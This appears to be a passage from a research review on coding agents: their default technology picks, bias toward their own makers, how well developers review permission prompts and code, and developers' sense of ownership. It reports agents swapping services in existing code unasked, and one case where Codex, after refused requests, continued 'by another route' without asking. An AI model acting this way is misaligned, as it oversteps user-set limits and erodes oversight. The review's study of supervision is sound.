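In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) put the same questions to both agents. Their top picks matched in seven of 12 categories, and in six of those seven the pick was custom code. In one comparison, Codex chose a product called Statsig 27% of the time, while Claude Code never chose it. A developer who switches agents may therefore end up using some different technologies.

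The language of the request can matter even more. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), three agents answered the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 5 picked at least one product from China's domestic market in about 1% of its English answers and 24% of its Chinese answers. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the share rose from about 3% to 49%. All the requests came from American IP addresses.

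This may be reasonable, since someone who writes in Chinese is more likely to have customers in China, where some Western services are hard to reach or pay for. But a developer in Toronto who writes in Chinese might get a text-message service meant for a market she doesn't serve, and she may not guess that the language she wrote in affected the choice.

The same study tested which company's language model the agents recommended for an app. Claude Code recommended Anthropic, its own maker, in all 60 of its answers, whereas the two Chinese agents never recommended their own makers in English. Each model ran inside its maker's agent, so the study can't show whether the preference comes from the model or from the agent's instructions. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which models favoured particular cloud providers and sometimes went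 beyond setting a default by replacing services in existing code without being asked.

### Convergence on common technologies

If many developers accept the same defaults, their programs may become more alike. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Twist and colleagues on eight language models. The models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases, and defaulted to Python even when speed was critical and Python was a poor fit.

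Ong suggests that this could reinforce itself. Agents recommend a tool because it is common in their training data, developers adopt it, and their projects become training data for the next models. Ong admits that nobody at Amplifying has measured the whole loop. The benchmark results also only partly fit this explanation, because agents chose newer libraries over Redux and Prisma, even though both were well established.

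Developers may also have good reasons to choose tools that their agent uses well. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), AI was asked to build applications such as a birthday reminder and a library management system with technologies that the researchers specified. The experimenter wrote no code and made no corrections. The successful attempts mostly used a few established frameworks, while attempts with newer or niche ones failed repeatedly. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) found that a model can use one library much better than another, even when the two do similar things and are about equally popular. Newer agents may handle unusual tools better, but a developer who picks a library her agent uses badly could still spend extra time debugging.

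Agents can change what gets built even when the developer makes a deliberate design choice. According to Ong, Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, has said that his team picked technologies the model could already use well. The team knew it had a choice and made it to suit the agent. This is harder to call a loss of control than accepting a default without noticing, but it pushes software in the same direction.

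### What developers would have chosen anyway

No people took part in Amplifying's runs, so the results show what agents prefer but not what developers would have chosen on their own. Developers also copy popular choices from colleagues, tutorials and their last project. Vercel makes Next.js and hosts websites, so many developers would probably have hosted the Next.js project there without an agent. If all of them would have, the agent's 100% preference for Vercel made no difference to where the project was hosted.

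The absence of Redux looks more suspicious because plenty of existing software uses it, though that software reflects years of earlier decisions and the benchmark used only new projects. The right comparison would be with developers starting similar projects today without an agent, but no published experiment seems to have made it. Participants in the Aporia study, for example, used an agent for both tasks.

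Research on cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound reasoning, gives some indirect evidence about whether AI suggestions influence developers. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, half of them students, work for an hour each on projects of their own choice. They also surveyed 22 other developers. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a file or writing a prompt, and labelled each one that seemed to involve a bias. They applied this label to 56% of the 808 actions that involved a language model.

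The study's category of fixation includes anchoring on an initial assumption despite later evidence. Fixation appeared in 76 of the actions involving a language model. Developers later undid, redid or discarded 33 of those 76 (43%), compared with 29% of all actions involving a language model.

The examples only partly support the idea that developers get stuck on the AI's first suggestion. One participant pasted in ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept running copies of the same code, but the cause was a wrong file path. She was fixated on her own diagnosis as much as on the suggestion. A better example is a developer who accepted a suggestion from GitHub Copilot, hit an error, and then remembered a different approach. "This suggestion kinda threw me off," the developer said. Zhou and colleagues classified this example as memory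 bias.

They also had a category for preferring default options and not looking for alternatives, but never observed this behavior. Yet in more than half of the survey responses, developers said that it happens often or always. Perhaps it is rarer than developers think. It is also hard to observe, because people who accept a default without noticing it don't do or say anything unusual.

Zhou and colleagues also labelled their sessions with the categories from a 2020 study of developers who had no language model, which allows a rough comparison. They found bias in 47% of actions, compared with 46% in the earlier study, and developers reversed 25% of their actions, compared with 53%. The two studies involved different people and projects, so this doesn't show that AI reduces wasted work, but it gives little reason to think that developers reasoned well before AI. Most participants in the newer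 study used chat tools and copied code themselves, which gave them more chances to notice a choice than an agent would.

One participant said they accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of Chart.js, a charting library, because they already had it in mind. Someone who saw only the finished code might credit that choice to the AI.

### Whether one line in an instruction file is enough

The usual reply to worries about defaults is that they are easy to change. A developer who prefers Redux can write "use Redux for state" in the project's instruction file and probably never see Zustand suggested again. Ong reports that an engineer at Cars24, a used-car company, cut "wrong architecture" suggestions by roughly 70% with a well-written file. The figure is one engineer's estimate, but the idea is plausible, and a default that takes ten seconds to override seems much less worrying than one developers can't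 change.

Instructions about the structure of code have less predictable effects. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, had an agent make 60 changes in a row to one part of a sample application for a veterinary clinic. One version used Spring, a common Java framework, where each new rule is usually a few more lines in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where each rule is a small separate function that a configuration file connects to the others. The agent worked under five conditions, with ten runs of each version per condition, which makes 6,000 changes in total:

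- It received only the request for each change.
- It also received a paragraph asking for well-structured code.
- An automatic quality check sent poorly graded changes back once for improvement.
- It received the exact formula for scoring the structure.
- A second agent reviewed each change, and the first agent then acted on the review.

Sagenschneider calculated how much each version varied across the first four conditions. The spread on each measure was the difference between the highest and lowest condition averages, divided by the overall average. The instructions barely affected the code's total complexity, but they did affect its arrangement. On 11 measures of arrangement, the spread was between 2.7 and 10 times as large for Spring as for OfficeFloor. With no extra instruction, 34% of all changes to the Spring version fell in a single file. With the formula, 12% did, close to OfficeFloor's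 11% with no extra instruction.

A few sentences in a prompt can evidently change a program's structure, but they can also have unwanted effects. In eight of the ten Spring runs that used the formula, the code never passed all the tests during the last 12 changes, compared with three of ten runs without it. The agent almost always got the new rule right but often broke an old one. The more spread-out structure didn't help on the study's other measures either. A fresh agent recovered slightly more of the rules from the Spring code, and changes to that code were cheaper and faster.

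Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor and says so prominently. The OfficeFloor project also contained a guide telling the agent to write small, separate functions, so the experiment can't show whether the framework or the guide kept the structure stable. Sagenschneider included the guide because, without it, the agent falls back on Spring patterns from its training. If that is right, a standing instruction can override a strong default through 60 changes. But the guide was much longer than one line, and Sagenschneider knew exactly which patterns to prevent.

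Lulla and Zhang plan to test instructions about technologies more directly. They will give Claude Code and Codex 25 programming tasks in each of two languages, and in each task the agent must either write something itself or import a library. Some runs will have no instruction file, while others will have one that states a mild preference or an outright ban. The researchers expect bans to work better than preferences. The study has no results yet, so it isn't clear how reliably one line changes this kind of choice.

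An instruction, like any other limit, covers only the choices its author knows about, even if the agent always follows it. An accountant building her first web app probably doesn't know that state management exists, so she can't write an instruction to override the agent's default.

It could help her to give a more general instruction, such as telling the agent to list every new library it uses, which doesn't require her to know the options. Lulla and Zhang will test this too, and they predict that agents will still leave some libraries out. Fable 5 sometimes offers information about its choices without being asked. In about a third of the custom code it wrote for Amplifying, it named a product that could replace the code later, including for all 16 caches it built.

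But a list of libraries covers only what the agent brings in from outside. If the agent writes the sign-in system itself, as Fable 5 did in 64% of its authentication picks, the list may be empty, and it won't show that sessions last thirty days.

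## Whether approving an agent's work involves judging it

A developer can see a choice and approve it without thinking about it. For example, an agent might put "sessions last thirty days" in the first line of its plan, and she might press yes out of habit. People who call developers approvers tend to assume that this is what usually happens, while their opponents assume that developers give most approvals some thought.

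A developer who approves an agent's work might have to judge several different things. If the agent asks to run a command that deletes the user table, she has to judge whether the action is safe. If she asked for a lockout after ten wrong guesses, she has to judge whether the code is correct and really does lock people out. If the plan proposes keeping customers logged in for thirty days, she has to judge whether that is a good design for customers who share computers. She can be careful about one of these and careless about another. Most of the research concerns safety or correctness.

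### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%. Anthropic thinks rates this high suggest that many users click through without reading.

The rate alone is weak evidence for that, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous, and approves 970. She might have refused all 10 dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones she didn't want, or she might have refused 30 harmless ones and approved every dangerous one. Her approval rate would be 97% in both cases.

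Dangerous actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess almost a million actions that agents of all kinds had taken through Anthropic's API. Claude classed only 0.8% of them as irreversible.

The 97% also excludes prompts that users have turned off. By June 2026, about half of the users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Someone who does this has decided once not to review those actions, which is different from reviewing a hundred prompts and approving them all.

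The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't approve everything. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language and usually appears once, whereas an approval prompt may show one cryptic command out of dozens. But in Claude Code, users also reject a plan to ask for changes, so some of those who did probably liked most of what they read. People who ask for a plan may also care more than average about how the agent does the work. Still, users seem to read many plans closely enough to object to something.

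### The planted-command test

A better test of whether people read permission prompts is to show them one they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

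Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, although Willison points out that this still lets 11% through.

This test is much more informative than the 97%, because every approval in it was a mistake. The decline over a session is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points, not the same people as they tire. Testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

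The testers weren't working on their own projects either. Someone who approves a command that would wipe a test environment loses nothing, and might look harder at a command aimed at an employer's database. But people who know they're being evaluated have a reason to be more careful than usual.

Anthropic also published the test to support making automatic checks the default, so it had an interest in a low score for humans. Its engineers conceded in the earlier post that the automatic check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. An average across 1,053 testers is weak evidence of how such careful reviewers would have scored.

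Anthropic also examined sessions from real work that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model rate the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different people and projects. But the results suggest that people sometimes approve damaging actions when the consequences are real.

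### When people do tell good requests from bad

An independent experiment found much better judgement, though in people who don't write software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions on average and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

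Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but which could hardly do any harm. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, so they evidently weren't approving everything or refusing at random.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most. Yan described each action in plain language, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, while a coding agent often shows a shell command. Nearly two in five of Yan's requests were inappropriate, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one such request in a whole session. Yan's experiment also had only 18 requests, so people had little time to form a habit. Approval can involve judgement when requests are few, readable and often worth refusing, but a coding agent's prompts rarely meet those conditions.

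Yan also found that people who choose to be asked about an action often approve it. Another 35 participants first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or ask to be consulted, and they chose to be consulted in 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about its overreach, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who had set no rules and had to allow or deny every action. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, because the participants' own rules determined which requests they saw. Still, a developer who tells her agent to ask before deleting anything may feel that she has dealt with the risk, even though she still has to judge each deletion when the agent asks.

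People who use coding agents say they review some requests carefully and approve others out of habit. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 users and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. More than three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but eventually "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

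If three-quarters of Anthropic's testers had really looked harder at risky requests, more than 13.6% of them should have refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers may have cared less than people do at work, or people may overestimate their own vigilance. Salerno and colleagues expect such overestimation in their own data, and say their figure for the share of people who have become less careful is probably too low.

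### Automation complacency

People tend to monitor a machine less closely once it has proved reliable, especially when they have other work to do. Researchers call this automation complacency and were studying it decades before coding agents. As *Looks Fine to Me* recounts, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. The problem may therefore get worse as agents improve, because a developer who sees one mistake a month gets less practice at catching mistakes than one who sees five a day.

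*Looks Fine to Me* tested how well people catch mistakes in code. Its 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. Each used a coding agent to build six small functions, such as one that adds up what members of a club owe. The agent wrote its code straight into the file, and participants could then read it, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent. Each function had to pass automatic checks before it could be handed in, but participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

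The researchers arranged for the agent to give each participant two correct functions, two with a visible failure and two with a silent defect. Visible failures made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. Functions with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In the billing function, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

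Participants readily identified the visible failures, which isn't surprising, since the comment described the error and they couldn't move on until the checks passed. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

Participants also rated how confident they were that each finished function met all the requirements. For functions with silent defects, the average was 4.13 out of 5. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. People who did fix it were only slightly more confident, with averages of 4.30 against 4.12 in the first half of the study and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. The paper gives no separate averages for the correct functions or the visible failures, so we can't tell whether people were less sure of functions with silent defects than of correct ones.

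Most participants were trying to judge the code. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required checks:

- In 23 cases they checked only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.
- In 40 cases they examined a risk that was relevant to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect.
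- In 30 of those 35 cases they recognised the defect, and in 26 they also fixed it. In the other five, the evidence was in front of them and they misread it.

Two more defects were fixed in other ways. A useful check for the billing defect was to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member. A participant who did this could see that the total wasn't zero and conclude that something was wrong. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the defect.

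Most of Anthropic's testers probably didn't stop to consider the dangerous command. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* mostly considered the code, but often looked in the wrong place and came away reassured. Telling people to pay attention might therefore have helped the testers more than the participants.

The share of silent defects fixed rose with skill, from 17% among self-described beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was unrelated to success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the functions they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't.

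They also improved with feedback. After the first three functions, the researchers showed them how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks in the second half were better targeted, though no more frequent. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. That suspicion is useful in an experiment but unlikely to last through months of ordinary work.

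A visible failure may also make people more alert, though perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct function came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This is consistent with automation complacency, but the second group had only six people, so the result is only suggestive.

The 39% depended heavily on the defects, so it isn't a general rate at which people catch an agent's mistakes. Nine of the 12 participants fixed the billing function, but only one fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The functions were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. However, four of the six functions started out broken, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is usually right.

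### Reviewing code but not actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they review both agents' code and agents' actions. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, compared with 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

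The 61% figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes developers who approve internet access without close review but examine every deletion. Wu and colleagues accept that approving familiar or low-risk actions without close review can be reasonable. Developers were also somewhat more careful with the riskier types of action: 21% often approved reading secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for using the internet or outside services.

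Developers who inspected diffs were also less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives a developer something concrete to check before approving. It's also possible that developers who read diffs tend to check everything.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about accidents seems unlikely to make people careless, so something else about these developers or their work probably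 explains the difference.

Half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents write.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and 175 people gave usable answers:

| What they wanted | Share of answers | Typical requests |
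|---|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% | Getting the task right, checking it, and fitting the existing project |
| Work they can observe | 35% | Seeing what the agent did and why; getting questions instead of guesses |
| Firm limits | 34% | Control over what the agent may access, change or delete |
| Reversible mistakes | 19% | Rollback, saved checkpoints and isolated test environments |

Answers could fall into more than one row, and 59% included at least one of the last three. Those three would help even a developer who doesn't read every prompt. For example, carelessly approving a deletion does much less harm if she can undo it with one command.

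But people might not use everything they ask for. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted a permanent record of what the agent had done, yet 42% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept or audited logs of agents' actions.

### Selective supervision or fading attention

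Developers who approve more without looking may be supervising better or worse, depending on what they do with the attention they save. The most relevant data come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, published when Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

New users let Claude run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that users stop checking each action in advance and start watching for moments when they need to step in. This would be selective supervision, in which people focus their attention where it matters.

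Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users may approve each action only because the default settings require it. The two trends may also be connected because a user who gets a prompt for each action can refuse the action at that point, while one who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent.

Not every interruption is a sign of supervision, either. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users already had enough help to continue on their own.

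The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more sceptical account of the same figures, pointing out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. A low rate of intervention can mean that nobody is watching or that nothing is going wrong. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and many probably give the user no reason to intervene. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

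Other evidence also suggests that users supervise agents selectively. Users reject plans far more often than prompts, and many say they check deletions more carefully than other requests. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

The rival explanation is that attention fades. It fits the decline in Anthropic's planted-command test and the admission by a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents that they have become less careful. It also fits another result from Wu and colleagues. Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't make up for it with more safeguards, and they tended to approve more actions without close review.

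For permission prompts, fading attention seems the better explanation. To supervise selectively, a developer has to notice whether a request is unusual before deciding to skip it, and she can't do that once she has stopped reading. She may be right to approve the fortieth request to list the files in a folder without reading it, but the same habit may lead her to approve the next request, which deletes the folder. If she had been saving her attention for dangerous requests, she should have examined the planted command.

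Selective supervision is a more plausible description of how developers oversee the general direction of the work. Developers who reject a plan or stop an agent that has misunderstood them are clearly making a judgment. But they can react only to what they notice, and an agent editing the wrong page is easier to notice than one that fails to account for refunds.

### The missing evidence about design

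None of these studies directly measures whether developers judge the merit of a design when they approve it.

| Evidence | Safety of an action | Correctness of a change | Merit of a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate for prompts (Anthropic) | Only indirectly | No | No |
| Planted-command test (Anthropic) | Yes | No | No |
| Simulated assistant (Yan) | Partly; it measures whether the user had asked for the action | No | No |
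| Permission survey (Salerno and colleagues) | Self-reported | A little, through questions about review | No |
| *Looks Fine to Me* | No | Yes | No |
| Survey of 203 developers (Wu and colleagues) | Self-reported | Self-reported | Only as a reason for stopping the agent |
| Interruptions (Anthropic) | Mixed with other reasons | Mixed with other reasons | Mixed with other reasons |
| Rejection rate for plans (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Probably, in some cases |

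The rejection rate for plans comes closest to measuring judgement, but Anthropic doesn't report why people rejected them. A developer may refuse a plan because it uses a second database where one would do, which is a judgement about design, but she may also refuse it because the agent misread her request or because she has changed her mind about the feature. The approvals are just as hard to interpret, since the 61% who approved their plans may have weighed every line or, like Nikos, missed the one they would have changed.

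Claude does leave some design questions to users. The most common reason it stopped work by itself, at 35% of such stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic doesn't report how users chose, so it's unclear how many compared the options and how many just took the first.

Permission prompts are a poor place to judge a design, because refusing an action doesn't rule out the approach behind it. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had set. Similarly, a developer who refuses to let the agent install a sign-in library may find that it has written its own sign-in code instead, so the agent has still decided how to build the page.

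Design judgement is also harder to test than the others. Almost anyone would agree that an agent shouldn't wipe a live database, and a billing function that ignores refunds contradicts its written requirements. But thirty-day sessions may suit one website and endanger customers on another. An experimenter can't count a developer's approval of such sessions as a mistake without knowing who the developer's customers are and what she wanted for them, which she may never have thought about.

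## How delegation changes developers' sense of ownership and responsibility

A developer who merges a login page written by an agent may not feel that it is hers, whether she reviewed it carefully or approved it out of habit. Studies of people who program with AI mostly find that their sense of ownership weakens as the AI does more of the work. Yet people who feel little ownership of their code often still say they would take responsibility for it.

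A developer's sense of responsibility is how far she feels answerable for the code, which is different from feeling that she owns it. Accountability is the duty other people hold her to, and she can accept it without feeling either ownership or responsibility.

### Where felt ownership comes from

Psychologists studied feelings of ownership at work long before coding agents existed. An employee may feel that a cubicle is hers, for example, although it legally belongs to the company. An influential 2001 theory by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks traces this feeling to controlling a thing, knowing it intimately, and investing oneself in it.

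A developer who writes a login page by hand gets all three: she decides what each line does, learns where the user records are because she can't write the page otherwise, and puts in an afternoon of effort and some of her own ideas. If she asks an agent to "add a login page" instead, the agent makes most of the small choices, she can merge the diff without learning how the page works, and she may contribute only the prompt and a quick look at the result.

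But delegation doesn't have to weaken all three. A developer who rewrites the agent's plan and stops it twice still has a good deal of control. She gains knowledge if she reads the whole diff, and she invests something of herself if she spends a morning writing acceptance criteria. If the theory is right, her sense of ownership should depend on how she delegates as well as how much.

Feeling less ownership isn't always bad. In 2011, Norton, Mochon and Ariely found that people would pay 63% more for furniture they had assembled themselves than for the same furniture preassembled. They called this the IKEA effect and noted that people can overvalue their own creations, even badly built ones. A developer who feels less attached to a login page might find it easier to see its faults or throw it away.

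Researchers measure ownership in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare. According to *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*, researchers in some studies of AI-assisted writing ask who a text should belong to, while those in another ask about responsibility, personal connection and emotional attachment. Software engineering researchers have traditionally used "code ownership" to mean who wrote a component, as *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) explains.

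### Ownership at three levels of AI autonomy

*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) measured several of these things separately. Participants programmed with an AI assistant at three levels of autonomy. The assistant gave minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and wrote the complete code at the high level. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), a research note on authorship and responsibility, reports that the study had 30 participants. Each worked at all three levels, so the researchers could compare the same person across levels.

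Possession, roughly the sense that the code is "mine", fell with each increase in the AI's contribution. Identity, roughly how much people see themselves in the code, was similar at the low and medium levels but fell substantially at the high level. Participants felt less responsible at the medium and high levels than at the low level, but they felt some responsibility at every level.

The different pattern for identity suggests that a developer who accepts many suggestions while writing a login page can feel that the page is less hers and still recognise herself in it. That recognition seems to fade when the AI writes the whole page, which is how people normally use coding agents. But the three levels differed in how much code the AI wrote, and a developer who corrects an agent fifteen times may feel differently from one who receives a finished program.

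Participants attributed ownership and responsibility mainly to the human at the low level, were unsure at the medium level, and attributed both mainly to the AI at the high level.

Seo and colleagues also asked participants what they would tell other people about the code. As the AI contributed more, participants became less comfortable telling technical reviewers that the code was their own. But they remained just as willing to describe how they had made it, and to accept accountability for production systems, which real users depend on.

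This gap between how much developers feel they own the code and how far they accept accountability for it is the study's most important result for the dispute about approvers. It offers some reassurance to anyone who worries that developers will disown what their agents write. A likely explanation is that developers see accountability as part of the job, whoever wrote the code, just as they do with code they inherit.

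However, accepting accountability is easy before anything has gone wrong, and few professionals would want to say they refuse it. Camargo asks whether people would attribute code the same way after a failure as after a successful delivery, and points out that answering this would require evidence of how they behave after a failure. Seo and colleagues' finding doesn't provide that evidence, because it concerns only willingness to accept accountability.

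Well-known developers make similar statements in public. Armin Ronacher, one of the four early adopters whom Ververs and colleagues studied, writes, "I still treat every line as my responsibility." Simon Willison, another of the four, says that delivering code without proof that it works is a dereliction of duty. Both describe a standard they think developers should meet, and a developer can hold that standard while feeling quite distant from the code.

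Camargo cites research by Draxler and colleagues in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still publicly declared themselves its authors. Seo and colleagues found almost the reverse, as their programmers became more reluctant to claim the code. Camargo concludes that feeling ownership, claiming authorship and accepting responsibility can be separate judgements.

### Whether weaker ownership also weakens responsibility

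*Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026) tested the psychological theory more directly, although its 138 participants did a writing task rather than a programming one. Some wrote without AI, while others used a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt that they had less control, had invested less of themselves and knew the text less well. They also reported less self-congruity, roughly how well a thing fits a person's self-image. Their sense of ownership was lower as a result.

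People who used AI felt less ownership of the text and less responsibility for it. In the study's analysis, the fall in ownership fully explained the fall in responsibility. Once the researchers accounted for how much ownership people felt, using AI had no further effect on how responsible they felt.

This is compatible with the steady accountability that Seo and colleagues found. Participants in both studies felt less responsible when AI did more, but Seo and colleagues also measured willingness to accept accountability, which held steady. *Delegated Minds* doesn't report on that willingness. A developer can therefore feel less responsible for a login page while fully accepting that she would have to explain its failure to her employer.

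The claim that ownership drives responsibility is less certain than the claim that AI reduces both. Rose and colleagues varied whether people had an assistant but didn't separately vary how much ownership they felt. Something else, such as having thought less about the text, could have lowered both feelings. Code also differs from a short piece of writing because other people rely on it and someone may have to maintain it for years.

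If the feelings do move together in programming, losing them could affect how developers behave. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites earlier research on technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later work harder. Developers who went back to fix their own technical debt said their main motivation was a sense of responsibility for their code. A developer who no longer feels that responsibility may still fix the login page when her manager asks, but she may be less likely to tidy it up without being asked.

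### Explaining code written with AI

*More Code, Less Understanding?*, an experiment by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues for *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, uses "ownership" to mean understanding one's code well enough to explain it. The experiment tested whether participants could answer questions about code they had just produced, but did not ask them whether the code felt like theirs.

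The 69 participants were 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one programming task with AI and one without, and had up to 75 minutes per task. The professionals and researchers wrote a program to manage a list of gift ideas and added features to the game Snake. For the task with AI, participants had GitHub Copilot and could also use chat assistants such as ChatGPT. For the other task, they could search the web.

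After each task, OpenAI's o1 model generated questions about the participant's code. Some were about where the code did a certain thing, and others were about its logic or the reasons for a choice. One question asked which approach the participant had used to compare dates, and why. The researchers discarded 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or meaningless. They marked the answers themselves, without knowing who had used AI. Participants had up to 20 minutes to answer and could look only at their code.

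People's median score for completing the task was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. But the median share of questions they answered correctly was lower with AI, at 87.5% compared with 100%.

The 12.5-point difference between those medians probably exaggerates the effect. A statistical model that accounted for factors including the task, the participant's experience and the amount of code estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about one to 11. The estimate was still a decrease when the analysis included only each person's first task, which having done the other task could not have influenced. However, many participants answered everything correctly without AI, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal the full difference.

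AI's effect on understanding also varied a lot. Undergraduates did about equally well either way, with medians of 87% and 88%. The largest gap was on a task where master's students wrote a set of tests from scratch. AI raised the median completion score on this task from 42.5 to 100, but students who used it answered only 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't. Only a dozen students did this task across both groups, so the exact numbers mean little, but it makes sense that people would understand a task less well when AI did most of the work.

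Whether developers can explain the reasons behind their code helps show who designed it. A developer who can't say why her program compares dates as it does probably didn't choose the method by her own criteria. But Martin-Lopez and colleagues graded questions about reasons together with questions about where things were in the code, so their overall figure can't show how often developers couldn't say why. They also kept no logs of how people used the AI tools, and they counted someone who accepted a few completions the same as someone who had a chatbot write everything.

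### Students who used ChatGPT

Bergh, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, measured both what students felt and what they remembered. They gave undergraduates up to 30 minutes for three short C programming problems. They assigned students to two groups, one that could use ChatGPT and one that could use Google with its AI features turned off. They analysed results for 55 students.

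Afterwards, each student said what percentage of the submitted answers they considered their own. The average was 44.6% with ChatGPT and 80.8% without. On a five-point scale of psychological ownership, the average was 2.92 with ChatGPT and 4.30 without. Both differences are large, at slightly more than one standard deviation (Hedges' g of 1.05 and 1.11).

Programmers have long borrowed from websites and colleagues. Half of the students who had only Google claimed sole authorship of their code, and another 38% said they would acknowledge Google without calling it an author. So 100% sole authorship would be the wrong baseline for judging the ChatGPT group, in which two of 29 claimed sole authorship and 11 named ChatGPT as a co-author or the primary author.

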